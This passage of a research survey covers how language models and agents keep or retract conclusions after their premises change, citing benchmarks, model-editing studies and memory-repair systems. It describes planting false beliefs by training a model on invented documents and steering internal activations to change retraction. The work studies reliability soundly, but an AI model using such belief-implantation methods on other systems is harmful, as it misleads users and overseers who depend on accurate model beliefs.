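Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, separately scored several abilities needed to keep a running total. The model, Qwen3-8B without thinking, processed 400 ledger entries one at a time. For each entry, it wrote how many it had processed and either copied a code and added two numbers or reported that it had seen the code before. Over 20 runs, totalling 8,000 steps, it made no counting errors. Its error rate in copying and adding stayed between about 0.4% and 0.5% per step, but its error rate in recognising repeated codes rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second.

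Serval then added 10 to the count in one of the model's own earlier lines. In all 20 runs, the model went on counting from the wrong number. This was valid reasoning from a false premise, not self-conditioning, because the task required the model to carry the count forward and each new step was correct given the previous line. When each later message included the true count, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps.

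Irrelevant text had a similar effect on the count. When Serval inserted a block of it before every entry, the count went wrong in all 20 runs, but copying and adding did not get measurably worse. An agent that loads old notes before each step also adds text to its context, so the notes could make it lose track of a value it is carrying, even if they help with something else.

Repeating the true count before every entry fixed this too. Over 200 steps with the irrelevant text, the count failed in none of the 20 runs with this reminder, compared with 15 of 20 without a reminder and 19 of 20 with neutral text of the same length. A single reminder after the first error was less reliable. Of the 15 runs that had an error to correct, eight recovered for at least five steps, but four of those later failed again.

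It therefore seems sensible for an agent to restate important values at every step from a store outside the conversation. But in these tests Serval supplied the true count, and a research agent usually has no source of correct values. The tests also used only one small model and a count that goes up by one each time.

### Failed attempts left in the context

If the text of a retracted claim stays where a language model can see it, it may affect the model's later output. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) examined cases where an agent's tool call fails and its software records the call and the error message. In six very small models (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters), the probability of choosing the same failing call from four candidates rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 afterwards.

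Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement to separate the message's effect from that of the failed call itself. The call's presence alone accounted for 83% of the effect. Telling the model not to repeat the call did not help. Deleting the failed attempt and starting again made exact repetition 2.6 times as common, because it restored the context that had produced the mistake. Replacing the call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect.

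This suggests that an agent should see why a claim was retracted but not the claim's original wording. But the copying effect weakened as models grew, so it may matter little in the much larger models that run research agents.

*Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) tested three other small models by telling them to disregard any earlier claims and answer from their own knowledge. With the full earlier conversation still in context, one model gave 17 false answers to 46 questions, compared with none after a neutral conversation. The other two gave 4 false answers to 34 questions and 3 to 31, which could be due to chance.

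*Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) estimates that leaving a failed attempt in the context multiplies the error rate per step by 7.1, a more dramatic figure that deserves less weight. The estimate comes from two published results for one coding agent, which solved 76.1% of its tasks on the first try and 81.2% within three. If the tries had been independent, it would have solved 98.6% within three. But the same shortfall would also appear if some tasks were too hard for the agent on every try. Yang's own comparison data suggest this explanation, since another agent that started afresh on each try solved 49.5% of its tasks within five tries, when independence predicts 86.7%.

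### Errors repeated with a hedge

A model can also pass on an error without accepting it. In *When Generated Information Returns*, Liu (2026) had four models write short articles about 12 facts. In each of five rounds, every writer received six false accounts and two true ones, along with other material. For example, a NASA briefing on Mars took place in Washington, but the false accounts placed it in Houston. From the third round on, one group of writers also received the group's two articles from the previous round. A comparison group received outside accounts instead, three-quarters of them false.

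The table gives the results for the final round, in which each group produced 96 articles.

| What the article does | Outside accounts | Own articles returned | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the complete false claim | 85 | 92 | +7.29 (2.08 to 13.54) |
| Contains it without rejecting it | 70 | 74 | +4.17 (−4.17 to 11.46) |
| Endorses it | 22 | 14 | −8.33 (−22.92 to 6.25) |

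Returning the articles made the false claims more common, but the writers appeared to endorse them less often. The fall in endorsement could be due to chance, since its interval includes zero. The rise in false claims came mostly from one model, Kimi-K2.6, which wrote six of the seven extra articles. The comparison group also kept receiving mostly false accounts, so the study cannot show how quickly errors would build up in a mostly accurate record.

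An error can survive even when a writer hedges it. One generated article stated that "most community posts place the event in Houston". The writer did not endorse Houston, but the next writer sees the false location linked to the event and can repeat it with or without the hedge. In the final round with returned articles, all eight articles about the briefing mentioned Houston without endorsing or rejecting it.

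Research notes contain similar sentences, such as "an earlier run suggested a bound of 12, but this needs checking". A later agent that searches the notes for a bound will find 12. A separate status field would be safer than a caveat in the text because a program could use it to withhold unchecked values from steps that require checked ones.

Liu's other experiment removed the false details from earlier articles, for example by changing "place the event in Houston" to "place it in one location". New articles repeated the errors about as often after these edits. For the 12 facts, 71 of 96 new articles contained the complete false claim without rejecting it when the details remained, and 72 of 96 did after the edits.

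Hedged details may still do harm despite this result, because the edits changed only 28 of the 60 earlier articles in the full experiment, which included three extra facts, and the outside accounts still contained the false versions. One writer put the briefing in Houston again after the edit. Correcting one copy of an error probably achieves little while other copies remain, so the reasoner has to find and correct every entry that makes the same claim.

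### Wrong steps inside a chain of reasoning

An error can also enter a single piece of reasoning. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning*, gave eight models mathematics questions together with plausible but wrong equations. They scored each model on questions it had solved without those equations. By default, the models properly corrected the wrong equations in only 9.75% of cases. When told to correct any errors, they succeeded in 48.25%, made a faulty or incomplete correction in 34.75%, and attempted none in 17%. Even with that instruction, the wrong equations lowered accuracy by 10% to 72% in relative terms.

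Corrections worked best at the start of the reasoning, so Feng and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on examples that corrected the error in the first step. Together with the instruction, this training raised the model's accuracy on questions with wrong equations from 85.64% to 95.68%. On questions without wrong equations, accuracy fell from 98.03% to 95.71%.

These correction rates are for older models, the strongest of which was GPT-4o-mini. The errors came from the user, and a model may treat a user's equation as an instruction, so it might respond differently to a claim in its own notes.

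Newer results show better recovery from errors, though it varies by task. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that large reasoning models often reach the right answer after an experimenter inserts an error into their reasoning. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), thinking models recovered from detected failures two to three times as often as ordinary models on tasks that reward step-by-step computation. But their recovery rate was only 23% on one set of visual puzzles, and ordinary models recovered more often on LogiQA2, a logic test.

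A model can reach the right answer without correcting its error. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes self-correction from bypass, in which the model reaches the answer without relying on the corrupted step. If an agent stores its reasoning, a bypass may leave the false step in the record alongside a correct answer, and later work may use that step.

Timing still matters in a newer model, Qwen3-4B with thinking on. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) had the model continue its own failed solutions from ten points in each. In the examples shown, it often succeeded from early points, but its success rate dropped sharply at later ones and stayed low. An agent may therefore do better to return to a point before the error than to add a correction at the end.

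*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) tested four models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4, and concluded that their main difficulty is noticing errors as they write. But the models solved fewer than 40% of cases even when someone had located the error for them, so they seem to have serious difficulty fixing errors too.

### How much earlier findings help

An agent that ignored its earlier results would avoid many of these errors, but it would also lose what it had learned. *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues, 2026) measured part of that loss in AutoDiscovery, a system that proposes hypotheses about a dataset and tests them by running code. AutoDiscovery looks for surprises, meaning results that substantially change a language model's estimate of how likely a hypothesis is to be true. The original version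 didn't show the model any earlier findings when it took the model's estimate before each test, so it could count similar results as surprises repeatedly.

Agarwal and colleagues instead showed GPT-5-mini the 25 most similar earlier hypotheses and their results before asking for its estimate. Across five datasets, with 200 hypotheses per run, the average number of surprises fell from 85.1 to 53.3. They describe this net drop, about 37.5%, as spurious surprises. Showing the earlier results removed 53.5% of the original surprises but created new ones equal to 16% of the original number, because it sometimes moved the model's estimate away from the result of the test that followed.

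Human experts also judged that some of the surprises were not entirely new. They considered the related earlier findings informative for 13 of 44 surprising hypotheses in neuroscience and eight of 32 in social science. Showing the model only similar findings also left slightly fewer surprises than showing it all of them, which left 56.9 per run. An agent can therefore benefit from its record without loading all of it into every context.

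The researchers then changed the search to favour unfamiliar hypotheses and avoid those that earlier findings already predicted. The changed search, which also removed near-duplicates, found 30.62% more surprises that earlier findings had not predicted, or about 41 more in a run of 500 tests. The gain was about half as large when the original search also removed near-duplicates.

This experiment is good evidence that building on past results saves effort, but that benefit can't be compared directly with the harm in the other experiments. It measured whether findings were new to the model, not whether they were true, and nobody planted a false finding to see how far it would spread. The 16% still shows that earlier findings can mislead the model and that a new test can expose the mistake.

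The improved search makes such tests less likely, because it skips a hypothesis when earlier findings have greatly changed the model's estimate of it. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that this may suppress hypotheses worth revisiting. In the example log, the record already implied R2, and the conflict appeared when O contradicted it. A search that avoided predictable results would probably not have tested R2, so a system that uses such a search should reserve some tests for conclusions it already expects to be true.

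## Experiments on whether models give up conclusions that have lost their support

A reasoner that withdraws a premise can err by keeping a conclusion that has lost its support or by dropping one that the change did not affect. AGM theory's demand for minimal change is meant to prevent the second error. If the reasoner in the example log gives up A, it should stop accepting R1, R2 and R5 but keep R3 and R4. A model that never drops a conclusion gets R3 and R4 right, and one that drops every conclusion gets the other three right, so a useful test has to include both kinds of case and score them separately.

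### Belief-R

An early benchmark, Belief-R, adapts a puzzle from psychology to test whether models withdraw a conclusion when new information undermines it. Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024) present it in *Belief Revision: The Adaptability of Large Language Models Reasoning*. A model reads that a student will study late in the library if she has an essay to finish, and that she has one. It should conclude that she will study late. Then it reads a third sentence. Most people withdraw the conclusion if the third sentence is "If the library stays open, she will study late in the library," because the library might close. They keep it if the sentence is instead "If she has textbooks to read, she will study late in the library."

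The model should withdraw its conclusion in 1,074 of the questions and keep it in 670. The combined score averages the model's accuracy on the two kinds of question, so a model that kept every conclusion would score 50%. Wilie and colleagues tested about 30 models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet, and the best reached only about 50%. Models that did well on one kind of question usually did badly on the other, and prompting them to reason step by step barely helped.

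The way the answers were marked makes these scores hard to interpret. In strict logic, the sentence about the library doesn't cancel either of the first two premises, so the conclusion still follows. Wilie and colleagues took their correct answers from human annotators, and kept only the questions on which at least four out of five agreed. But the models were asked what "necessarily" had to follow, so a perfectly logical model would have kept every conclusion and scored 50%.

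### Removing a premise

*DeltaLogic* (Dhanda, 2026) avoids this ambiguity by changing the premises themselves. In each episode, a model reads some premises and labels a claim as true, false or uncertain. Dhanda then makes one of four kinds of small edit to the premises, and the model labels the claim again.

| Edit | What changes | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Support insertion | A new premise supports the claim | Accept the claim |
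| Defeating-fact insertion | A new fact overturns the earlier answer | Give up the earlier answer |
| Support removal | A premise behind the answer disappears | Answer "uncertain" |
| Irrelevant-fact addition | An unrelated fact appears | Keep the earlier answer |

Besides accuracy before and after the edit, Dhanda reports three measures. Inertia is the share of episodes in which the model kept its old answer, counting only those in which that answer was right at first and the correct answer then changed. Over-flip is the share of episodes in which the model changed a correct answer that should have stayed the same. Abstention is the share of second answers that were "uncertain".

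| Model | Episodes | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Inertia | Over-flip | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 30 | 30% | 40% | 40% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 30 | 67% | 47% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 20 | 65% | 45% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 20 | 95% | 85% | 20% | 10% | 35% |

Qwen3-4B got every support-removal episode wrong. Qwen3-1.7B responded correctly to every inserted support, but to none of the removals or defeating facts. According to Dhanda, a model can react to a new sentence that supports a claim, but after a removal it has to work out that its earlier reason has gone. Removal is also the harder case for a research record, because when an agent retracts A, it receives no new information about R1.

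The smallest model answered "uncertain" every time after the edit, so it got every removal right without revising anything. A test therefore needs to measure how often models abstain.

The samples are very small. Qwen3-4B's fall from 65% to 45% means it went from 13 correct answers out of 20 to nine. All four models are tiny by current standards, and Dhanda had them choose a label directly, with no written reasoning. The old premises also stayed in the conversation, so some of the inertia may come from small models' tendency to copy a failed attempt that is still in context. The results establish that some models fail in this way, but they can't be used to estimate how often a large reasoning model would. Phi-4-mini did much better than Qwen3-4B at a similar size, so size isn't the only factor even among small models.

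### Evidence that arrives during a conversation

*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tested larger models on longer exchanges. It generates conversations in which each turn adds one fact and then repeats a question about a hypothesis. In default-reasoning tasks, a rule holds unless an exception turns up. In inheritance tasks, members of a class share its properties unless something blocks them. The objects have invented names such as "Kitylu", so a model can't rely on prior knowledge of real things such as penguins. A program works out the correct answer after every turn. The main set has 900 conversations and 18,390 questions.

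The researchers looked at turns where a model had just accepted the hypothesis. They compared its accuracy when the next fact supported the hypothesis with its accuracy when the next fact defeated it, and called the difference confirmation bias. The difference was statistically significant in 17 of the 19 combinations of model and task type that they could test. The table gives its size for some of these combinations. A value of 1 would mean that a model handled every supporting fact correctly and every defeating fact incorrectly.

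| Model | Default reasoning | Inheritance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-32B with thinking | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.22 | 0.48 |

The problem varies more in severity than the count of 17 suggests. One of them is the 0.01 for Qwen3-32B with thinking, which is negligible in practice. At the other extreme, GPT-5.1 answered correctly only 3.5% of the time after being given a defeating fact in default reasoning.

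"Confirmation bias" may also be the wrong name for the gap. Repeating "yes" is correct when a fact supports a hypothesis the model already accepts and wrong when a fact defeats it. Any tendency to repeat the last answer, whatever its cause, would produce the gap, so it seems safer to treat the gap as a measure of inertia.

GPT-5.1 can clearly revise its conclusions, since its gap was much smaller on inheritance tasks. It may have interpreted the rules about exceptions differently from the program that graded its answers. It also rarely made the opposite error of changing an answer it should have kept. When a fact concerned an unrelated branch of an inheritance tree, it did this less than 1% of the time, compared with 36% for Llama-3.1-8B. A single accuracy figure would not show this contrast.

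Some models correctly labelled a fact as counting against the hypothesis but still didn't change their answer. GPT-5-mini labelled 95.4% of the defeating facts as weakening the hypothesis, but gave the correct answer about the hypothesis in only 20.3% of those turns. For Llama-3.1-70B the figures were 85.1% and 14.9%. The models may have treated a weakened hypothesis as one that could still be true, although the test's rules don't allow that. Still, the pattern resembles the failed agent runs in which an agent acknowledged an error but carried on.

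The order of the two questions strongly affected the results. When Sadhu and colleagues asked about the effect of the new fact first, Gemma-4-31B's accuracy in labelling defeating facts fell from 97% to 26%, and Qwen3-32B's gap rose from 0.67 to 0.82. An agent that checks its own conclusions may therefore get different results depending on how its designer orders the questions.

Written reasoning removed nearly all of Qwen3-32B's gap in default reasoning, but GPT-5-mini, which also reasons before answering, had a gap of 0.67. With only these two reasoning configurations, we can't tell which result is typical.

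### Correcting an observation in mid-game

In *Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Fan, Han and colleagues (2026) tested models on 474 small games, each at five levels of difficulty, in which the models had to collect their own evidence. In each game, a program hides something, such as a number or the structure of a network, and the model asks questions until it is ready to answer. In one version, the program answers the model's second question falsely and corrects itself on the next turn. The model has to discard what it inferred from the false answer and keep the rest.

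| Model | Games won, normal version | Games won, with one correction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-pro | 74.2% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.2% | 36.7% |
| Deepseek-3.2 | 45.5% | 40.2% |
| Qwen3-max | 43.7% | 36.0% |

These drops in performance are large for an error that lasted one turn. In a research record, an agent may build on a false result for weeks before anyone corrects it. The drops were larger than those from adding irrelevant text to the game, which lowered performance by about four percentage points for Gemini-3.1-pro and six for GPT-5.4. Leaving an entire previous game in the conversation did not lower performance. The models therefore seem to struggle with corrections specifically, not just with long or cluttered contexts.

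However, the test doesn't distinguish between a model that lost because it kept an inference from the false answer and one that lost because it threw away good inferences. A model could also lose for reasons unrelated to belief. Many of the failures in the normal games were replies in the wrong format, including 316 from Gemini-3.1-pro.

Another experiment by Fan and colleagues is relevant to whether a model can keep the justifications that a TMS needs. They gave each model all the evidence in a game, asked which observations were unnecessary, deleted those, and had the model solve the game again. Gemini-3.1-pro discarded 83% of the observations on average, and its success rate fell from 70.8% to 48.9%. GPT-5.4 discarded 76%, and its success rate fell from 54.8% to 37.9%. Both models evidently discarded evidence they needed. An agent that has to list the premises behind a result from memory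 may similarly leave some out, so it would be better for software to log what the agent uses as it works.

GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.1-pro are much stronger than the models in DeltaLogic, so the difficulty is not limited to small models. However, AI companies have since released stronger models, which may not lose as much.

### Retracting a wrong answer without a prompt

In all these tests, somebody tells the model that the evidence has changed. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, instead measured how often a model notices its own mistake when it has the knowledge it needs.

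The researchers asked questions that tend to produce wrong answers, such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City". If a model answered "Hillary Clinton", they asked it separately where Clinton was born, and kept the example only if this reply conflicted with the first answer. They then put the wrong answer back into the conversation and let the model continue writing.

| Model | Retracted, questions with two conditions | Retracted, questions that name a parent and ask for their celebrity child |
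|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 26% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11% | 3% |
| Olmo2-7B | 13% | 2% |

When these models did retract an answer, it was usually wrong (77% to 99% of the time), so their main error was keeping answers they should have dropped.

Yang and Jia then looked for the cause inside the models. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell correct answers from incorrect ones on unrelated questions. They applied it just after a model had given its answer. The probe predicted rather poorly whether the answer was correct, but much better whether the model would retract it. They concluded that the probe measures what the model believes at that moment, which can differ from what it would say if asked separately.

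To test whether this signal causes retraction, they changed it directly. Let v be the average internal state after correct answers minus the average after incorrect ones. They replaced the state h at the end of an answer with h + αv or h − αv, where α sets the strength of the change. Subtracting v made the models retract more than 70% of their answers, and adding it nearly eliminated retractions.

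This is good evidence that the signal causes retraction. It is less certain that the signal should be called a "belief", but the practical consequences are the same either way. Subtracting v makes a model retract correct answers as well as wrong ones, without helping it tell them apart. In one version of the experiment with Llama3.1-8B, only about half of the retracted answers were wrong, as would be expected from random retraction if the examples were evenly balanced. When a separate probe selected the answers to change, Llama3.1-8B retracted 74% of its wrong answers, and 81% of the answers it retracted were wrong. Ordinary training on examples of correct retraction worked about as well.

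A much simpler change, adding the word "is" after the model's answer, also helped in one case. Llama3.1-8B often stopped writing straight after its answer, before it could retract it. The added word forced it to continue, which raised its retraction rate from 26% to 57% on the first set of questions but made no real difference on the second.

Yang and Jia left out reasoning models, which they note retract frequently, so the low rates don't apply to most current research agents. The study was designed so that the models could recognise every error when asked about the facts separately, which may be more useful for such agents to know. An agent should therefore check a stored result in a fresh context, with questions that don't mention the result itself.

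### Conclusions held in a model's weights

A conclusion can also end up in a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, if, for example, developers train the model on an agent's past reports. The weights have no separate entry for R1 that someone could delete, so researchers use model editing, which makes small changes to the weights to change the model's answer to a particular question.

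*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) argues that model editing is belief revision and has the same unsolved problems. Suppose an editor makes a model accept that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Both could be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else, and the edit doesn't determine which. The choice between A, B and C in the example log has the same form. An edit also usually comes without a source or evidence, so the model has no basis for deciding how much to trust it.

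Other problems are specific to language models. A model trained on text by many authors may imitate many sets of beliefs instead of having one of its own. Its training data is also fixed, so nothing in training requires it to learn to revise a belief.

Retraction is also difficult because a typical edit replaces one answer with another, which corresponds to revision in AGM theory. An agent that finds a gap in the proof of R1 needs contraction, which removes R1 without replacing it. Hase and colleagues point out that when an edit only denies something, it is often unclear what the model should believe instead.

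#### Whether the consequences change too

Hase and colleagues also built a test in which they could calculate the right answer. They trained a model with 83 million parameters on artificial text about people and other subjects. Some facts in this text made others more likely. For instance, where someone studied affected their probable occupation:

p(occupation | person) = Σ p(occupation | school) × p(school | person)

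The sum runs over all the schools the person might have attended. If an edit changes the school, the most probable occupation may change too.

After the edits, the model gave the new answer to the edited question every time. But when a dependent answer should also have changed, the model almost always kept the outdated one, and its accuracy on those answers fell from 97% before the edit to 1%. Its answers about other subjects hardly changed.

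The model was so small that it hadn't learned what "and", "or" and "not" mean, and Hase and colleagues used only one editing method. Results for larger models are better but still poor. RippleEdits, a benchmark by Cohen and colleagues, tests whether the consequences of an edit change as well. According to *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, methods that edit weights averaged less than 50% on it. In *SUIT* (2025), three methods tested on 100 edits got only 19% to 26% of the logical consequences right. They also damaged facts that should have stayed the same, and the best method scored 60% on questions about other properties of the edited subject.

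Reducing one of the two errors can increase the other. If a footballer changes clubs, a model should update whatever depends on the club but not the player's nationality. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports that even a modest edit can corrupt facts that should stay fixed if those facts are densely clustered or close to the edited one.

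#### Why an edited fact isn't used

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) offers a convincing explanation of why models that learn a new fact often fail to update what follows from it. After ordinary training teaches a model that a woman is now a citizen of Japan, the model will say so when asked. But when asked for the head of state of her country, it often names the head of state of her old one. In tests on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the models recalled new facts 97% to 100% of the time but correctly answered only about 30% of the questions that built on them. For facts the models had learned earlier, they correctly answered just over half of such questions.

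To answer the second question, the model has to represent "her country" in its middle layers and then look up the head of state. Shi found that training changed the model's output without properly changing this representation. At the layer where the lookup ends, one model's representation was still closer to the old country than to the new one in 62% of cases. When Shi replaced it with the model's normal representation of the new country, most of the missing ability came back.

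Shi then added this goal to the training, so that the phrase "her country" would produce the same internal state as the name of the new country. Accuracy on the questions that build on a new fact rose to between 62% and 71%. But the retrained models kept only between 46% and 66% of the facts of the same type that they had known about other people. That was better than ordinary training, but still a large loss for one correction.

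The models had to answer without writing out any steps. Written reasoning probably avoids much of this problem, because a model that first writes "she is a citizen of Japan" can then read the new country from its own text. But an assumption that the model never writes down could still come from the old fact.

#### Training that goes deeper

One method of changing a model's beliefs also changes what the model infers from them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents that treated a false claim as true, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. One claim was that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then gave the model tasks in which the claim mattered only indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. The model usually relied on the false claim. A standard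 editing method, AlphaEdit, largely failed on the same tests.

The documents were based on detailed descriptions that included some implications of each claim, so part of this success may come from the model learning certain consequences directly instead of working them out. The method is still usable by someone who knows what the consequences are.

The more important result for retraction is that the false claims were hard to dislodge. When Slocum and colleagues told the model that its training had included something false and asked it to reason from first principles, it gave up the claims only slightly more often. It also kept most of them after a debate in which another model pointed out contradictions. In a separate test with Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning made almost no difference. Claims that contradicted basic science, such as a false law of gravity, were easier to dislodge. Plausible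 claims about obscure matters were the hardest, and most research results are of that kind.

The experiments measured how well false claims trained into a model hold up under argument, but they didn't test how well further training removes them. Even so, developers who train a model on an agent's findings may be unable to correct a mistaken finding just by telling the model about it. When Slocum and colleagues put the same false claims in the prompt instead, the model used them in its work but often abandoned them when challenged. An agent that expects to correct some of its results should therefore keep them in an external memory, where it can find and change individual entries.

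## Tests of agent memories that retract dependent records

An agent can change a single entry in an external memory, but it may have used that entry to write many others. A typical memory contains raw records, such as messages and tool outputs, along with summaries, cached answers and reusable procedures that the agent made from them. A dependency graph has an arrow from each entry to every entry the agent made from it. In the example log, arrows run from A and B to R1, and from R1 and C to R2. A correction to A casts doubt on every entry that can be reached from A by following the arrows.

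### Why search misses what a correction affects

Most agent memories search by similarity instead of storing these arrows. A program converts each entry into a list of numbers, so that texts about similar subjects get similar lists, and returns the entries closest to the current request. This works poorly for corrections, because a premise and a conclusion several steps removed from it may be about different subjects.

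*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from software publishing. An agent checks a library, a model the library uses, and the key that signed the model. All three pass, and the agent stores the results. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions a notice that the key is no longer valid. Six sessions after that, the user asks the agent to publish the library. A search for the library finds the entry recording that it passed, which was true when written, but misses the notice because the notice mentions only the key.

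If the search returns the same entries whether or not the key is still valid, the agent will make the same decision in both cases and be wrong in one of them, however clever it is. It can avoid this only by repeating the check, which is the work the memory was meant to save. In simulated conversations, an agent running on OpenAI's gpt-6-luna published 62% of the objects whose fault lay further up the chain. When it decided from an outdated entry without a new check, it published the object in 645 of the 657 cases where its search had found nothing about the fault, and in 199 of the 318 where the search had found something, so search is only part of the problem.

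*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested personal assistants for a similar weakness, using 400 scenarios in which a new fact undermines an old one without contradicting it. In one, a user cycles to work every day and months later mentions a broken leg. The assistant must say whether the old belief still holds, and respond to one request that wrongly assumes it and another that depends on the change without mentioning it. The best model scored 55.2%. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one memory system in that test failed to adapt its advice in 78.6% of the cases where it had retrieved the new evidence.

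Some of STALE's expected answers are debatable. In one scenario, dry heat has driven a bark scorpion indoors and into the user's boot. The expected answer is that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user could be on holiday. Some of the answers marked wrong may therefore be reasonably cautious.

### Withdrawing everything, then rebuilding

Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, assume that the memory has stored all its arrows. Their system responds when someone deletes an entry, corrects it, or changes the interface of a tool it relies on:

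1. It follows the arrows from the faulty entry and withdraws everything they reach, so the agent can't use any of it during the repair.
2. It works out how to rebuild each withdrawn entry. A program can recompute a cached calculation, a language model can rewrite a summary, and further training can change a skill held in a model's weights. If the remaining evidence is not enough, the entry stays out.
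3. It chooses which entries are worth rebuilding.
4. It rebuilds those in order, tests each new version, and puts back only the versions that pass. If one fails, everything that needs it stays out too.

The third step weighs value against cost. Let x_i be 1 if the system rebuilds entry i and 0 if it doesn't. Let w_i be the entry's value, c_i its cost, and λ the weight given to cost. Among the entries it is able to rebuild, the system picks those that maximise

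Σ w_i x_i − λ Σ c_i x_i, with x_i ≤ x_j whenever i needs the new version of j.

Suppose the reasoner corrects A in the example log and considers rebuilding R1, R2 and R5. The values below are invented. Each rebuild takes 10 units of work, and λ is 0.3, as in the main experiments.

| Entry | Needs | Value | Weighted cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | the corrected A | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| R2 | R1 | 5 | 3 | +2 |
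| R5 | R2 | 1 | 3 | −2 |

Only R2 is worth the effort of rebuilding it, but it needs R1. Rebuilding both gives a net value of +1. Rebuilding R5 as well would lower the total to −1, so R5 is left out.

With hundreds of entries there are too many combinations to try them all, but the minimum cut method finds the best one quickly. It treats the entries as junctions in a network of pipes. A pipe runs from a source to each entry with a positive net value, and from each entry with a negative net value to a drain. The capacity of each of these pipes is the size of its entry's net value. Pipes of unlimited capacity run from each entry to the entries it needs.

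A cut is a set of pipes whose removal separates the source from the drain, and the minimum cut is the one with the least total capacity. Here the only route is source → R2 → R1 → drain, with capacities 2, unlimited and 1, so the minimum cut removes the last pipe. R2 and R1 are still connected to the source, so the system rebuilds them. If R1's net value were −3, the minimum cut would remove the first pipe instead, and the system would rebuild nothing.

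The system also withdraws R4, because R1 contributed to it, and then has to rebuild it from D. A truth maintenance system that stored both justifications would restore R4 without redoing any work. MemoRepair's arrows record which entries contributed to R4, but not which of them would be enough to support it without the others.

#### What the tests found

Zhao and colleagues tested MemoRepair on stored records from two existing benchmarks, ToolBench and MemoryArena.

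| Method | Affected records still usable | Repair candidates restored | Relative repair cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six ordinary memory systems | 69.8–94.3% | none | not applicable |
| Withdraw everything, rebuild nothing | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Rebuild everything possible | 0% | 5.5–48.8% | 1.00 |
| MemoRepair | 0% | 5.1–45.1% | 0.57–0.76 |

The zeros in the first column follow from the design, because any program that has complete arrows and withdraws everything they reach will leave no dependent entries behind. The crude policy in the second row also leaves none. The six ordinary systems were not built to withdraw dependent entries, so their poor results are expected.

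MemoRepair restored 91.1% to 94.3% of what full repair restored, at 57% to 76% of the cost. But full repair always restored fewer than half of the candidates. After deletions in MemoryArena it restored only 5.5%, because most of the dependent entries needed the deleted one as an input. It restored more after corrections, which supply a replacement to compute from.

Zhao and colleagues estimate the effect on later tasks with a formula that counts missing and outdated entries, so it remains unclear how much an agent's work would improve. A small calculation by Lin and colleagues illustrates why selective repair can still be worthwhile. An agent has three linked projects, and a receipt that one of them relies on becomes invalid. Leaving the receipt in place produces a loss of 1/4. Resetting two of the projects produces a loss of 1/8, because the agent sometimes repeats finished work, and changing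 only what depended on the receipt produces no loss.

All of MemoRepair's results in the table assume that no arrows are missing. When Zhao and colleagues removed 1% of the arrows at random, 17.7% of the affected records stayed usable, and removing 5% left 61.8% usable. One missing arrow can prevent the system from finding any of the records beyond it. The figures are close to what we would expect if each affected record depended on an unbroken chain of 19 arrows, since 1 − 0.99^19 is about 17% and 1 − 0.95^19 is about 62%. Missing arrows would do more damage in a research record with longer chains and less in one with several routes to each result.

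Conclusions trained into a model's weights have to be corrected separately from those in the agent's memory store. After retraining alone, 83.4% of actions still relied on outdated information, because the old summaries and procedures were still in the store. Withdrawing those entries reduced that share to zero but barely changed what the weights contained. Combining retraining with withdrawal largely fixed both problems.

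### Accepting a claim before acting on it

MemoRepair starts work once somebody has reported an error. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemTX*, also try to stop agents from acting on a claim too early. In MemTX, storing a claim and accepting it are separate events. A new claim is tentative, and other agents normally can't see it until it passes four checks:

- The writer's confidence is at least 0.6, or the source is highly trusted.
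- The present falls within the period for which the claim is valid.
- The claim doesn't lose to an existing claim about the same property.
- Nothing it depends on is awaiting withdrawal.

The third check is a form of non-prioritized revision, because the newest claim isn't always accepted. A claim from a more trusted source replaces one from a less trusted source, and if two different sources are equally trusted, the user decides. The designer has to supply the ranking of sources, as with the orderings that AGM theory needs.

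MemTX blocks irreversible actions, such as refunds, while any claim outside the agent's current view of the store is still tentative, whatever that claim is about. A stricter setting also requires at least one fully accepted claim in the store, but that claim need not relate to the action. So even the stricter setting doesn't ensure that a refund is based on claims that passed the checks.

When the agent retracts a claim, MemTX follows the recorded links and treats each type of record differently.

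| Dependent record | What MemTX does |
|---|---|
| Belief | Revokes it permanently |
| Summary, profile, index entry or shared copy | Quarantines it for rebuilding |
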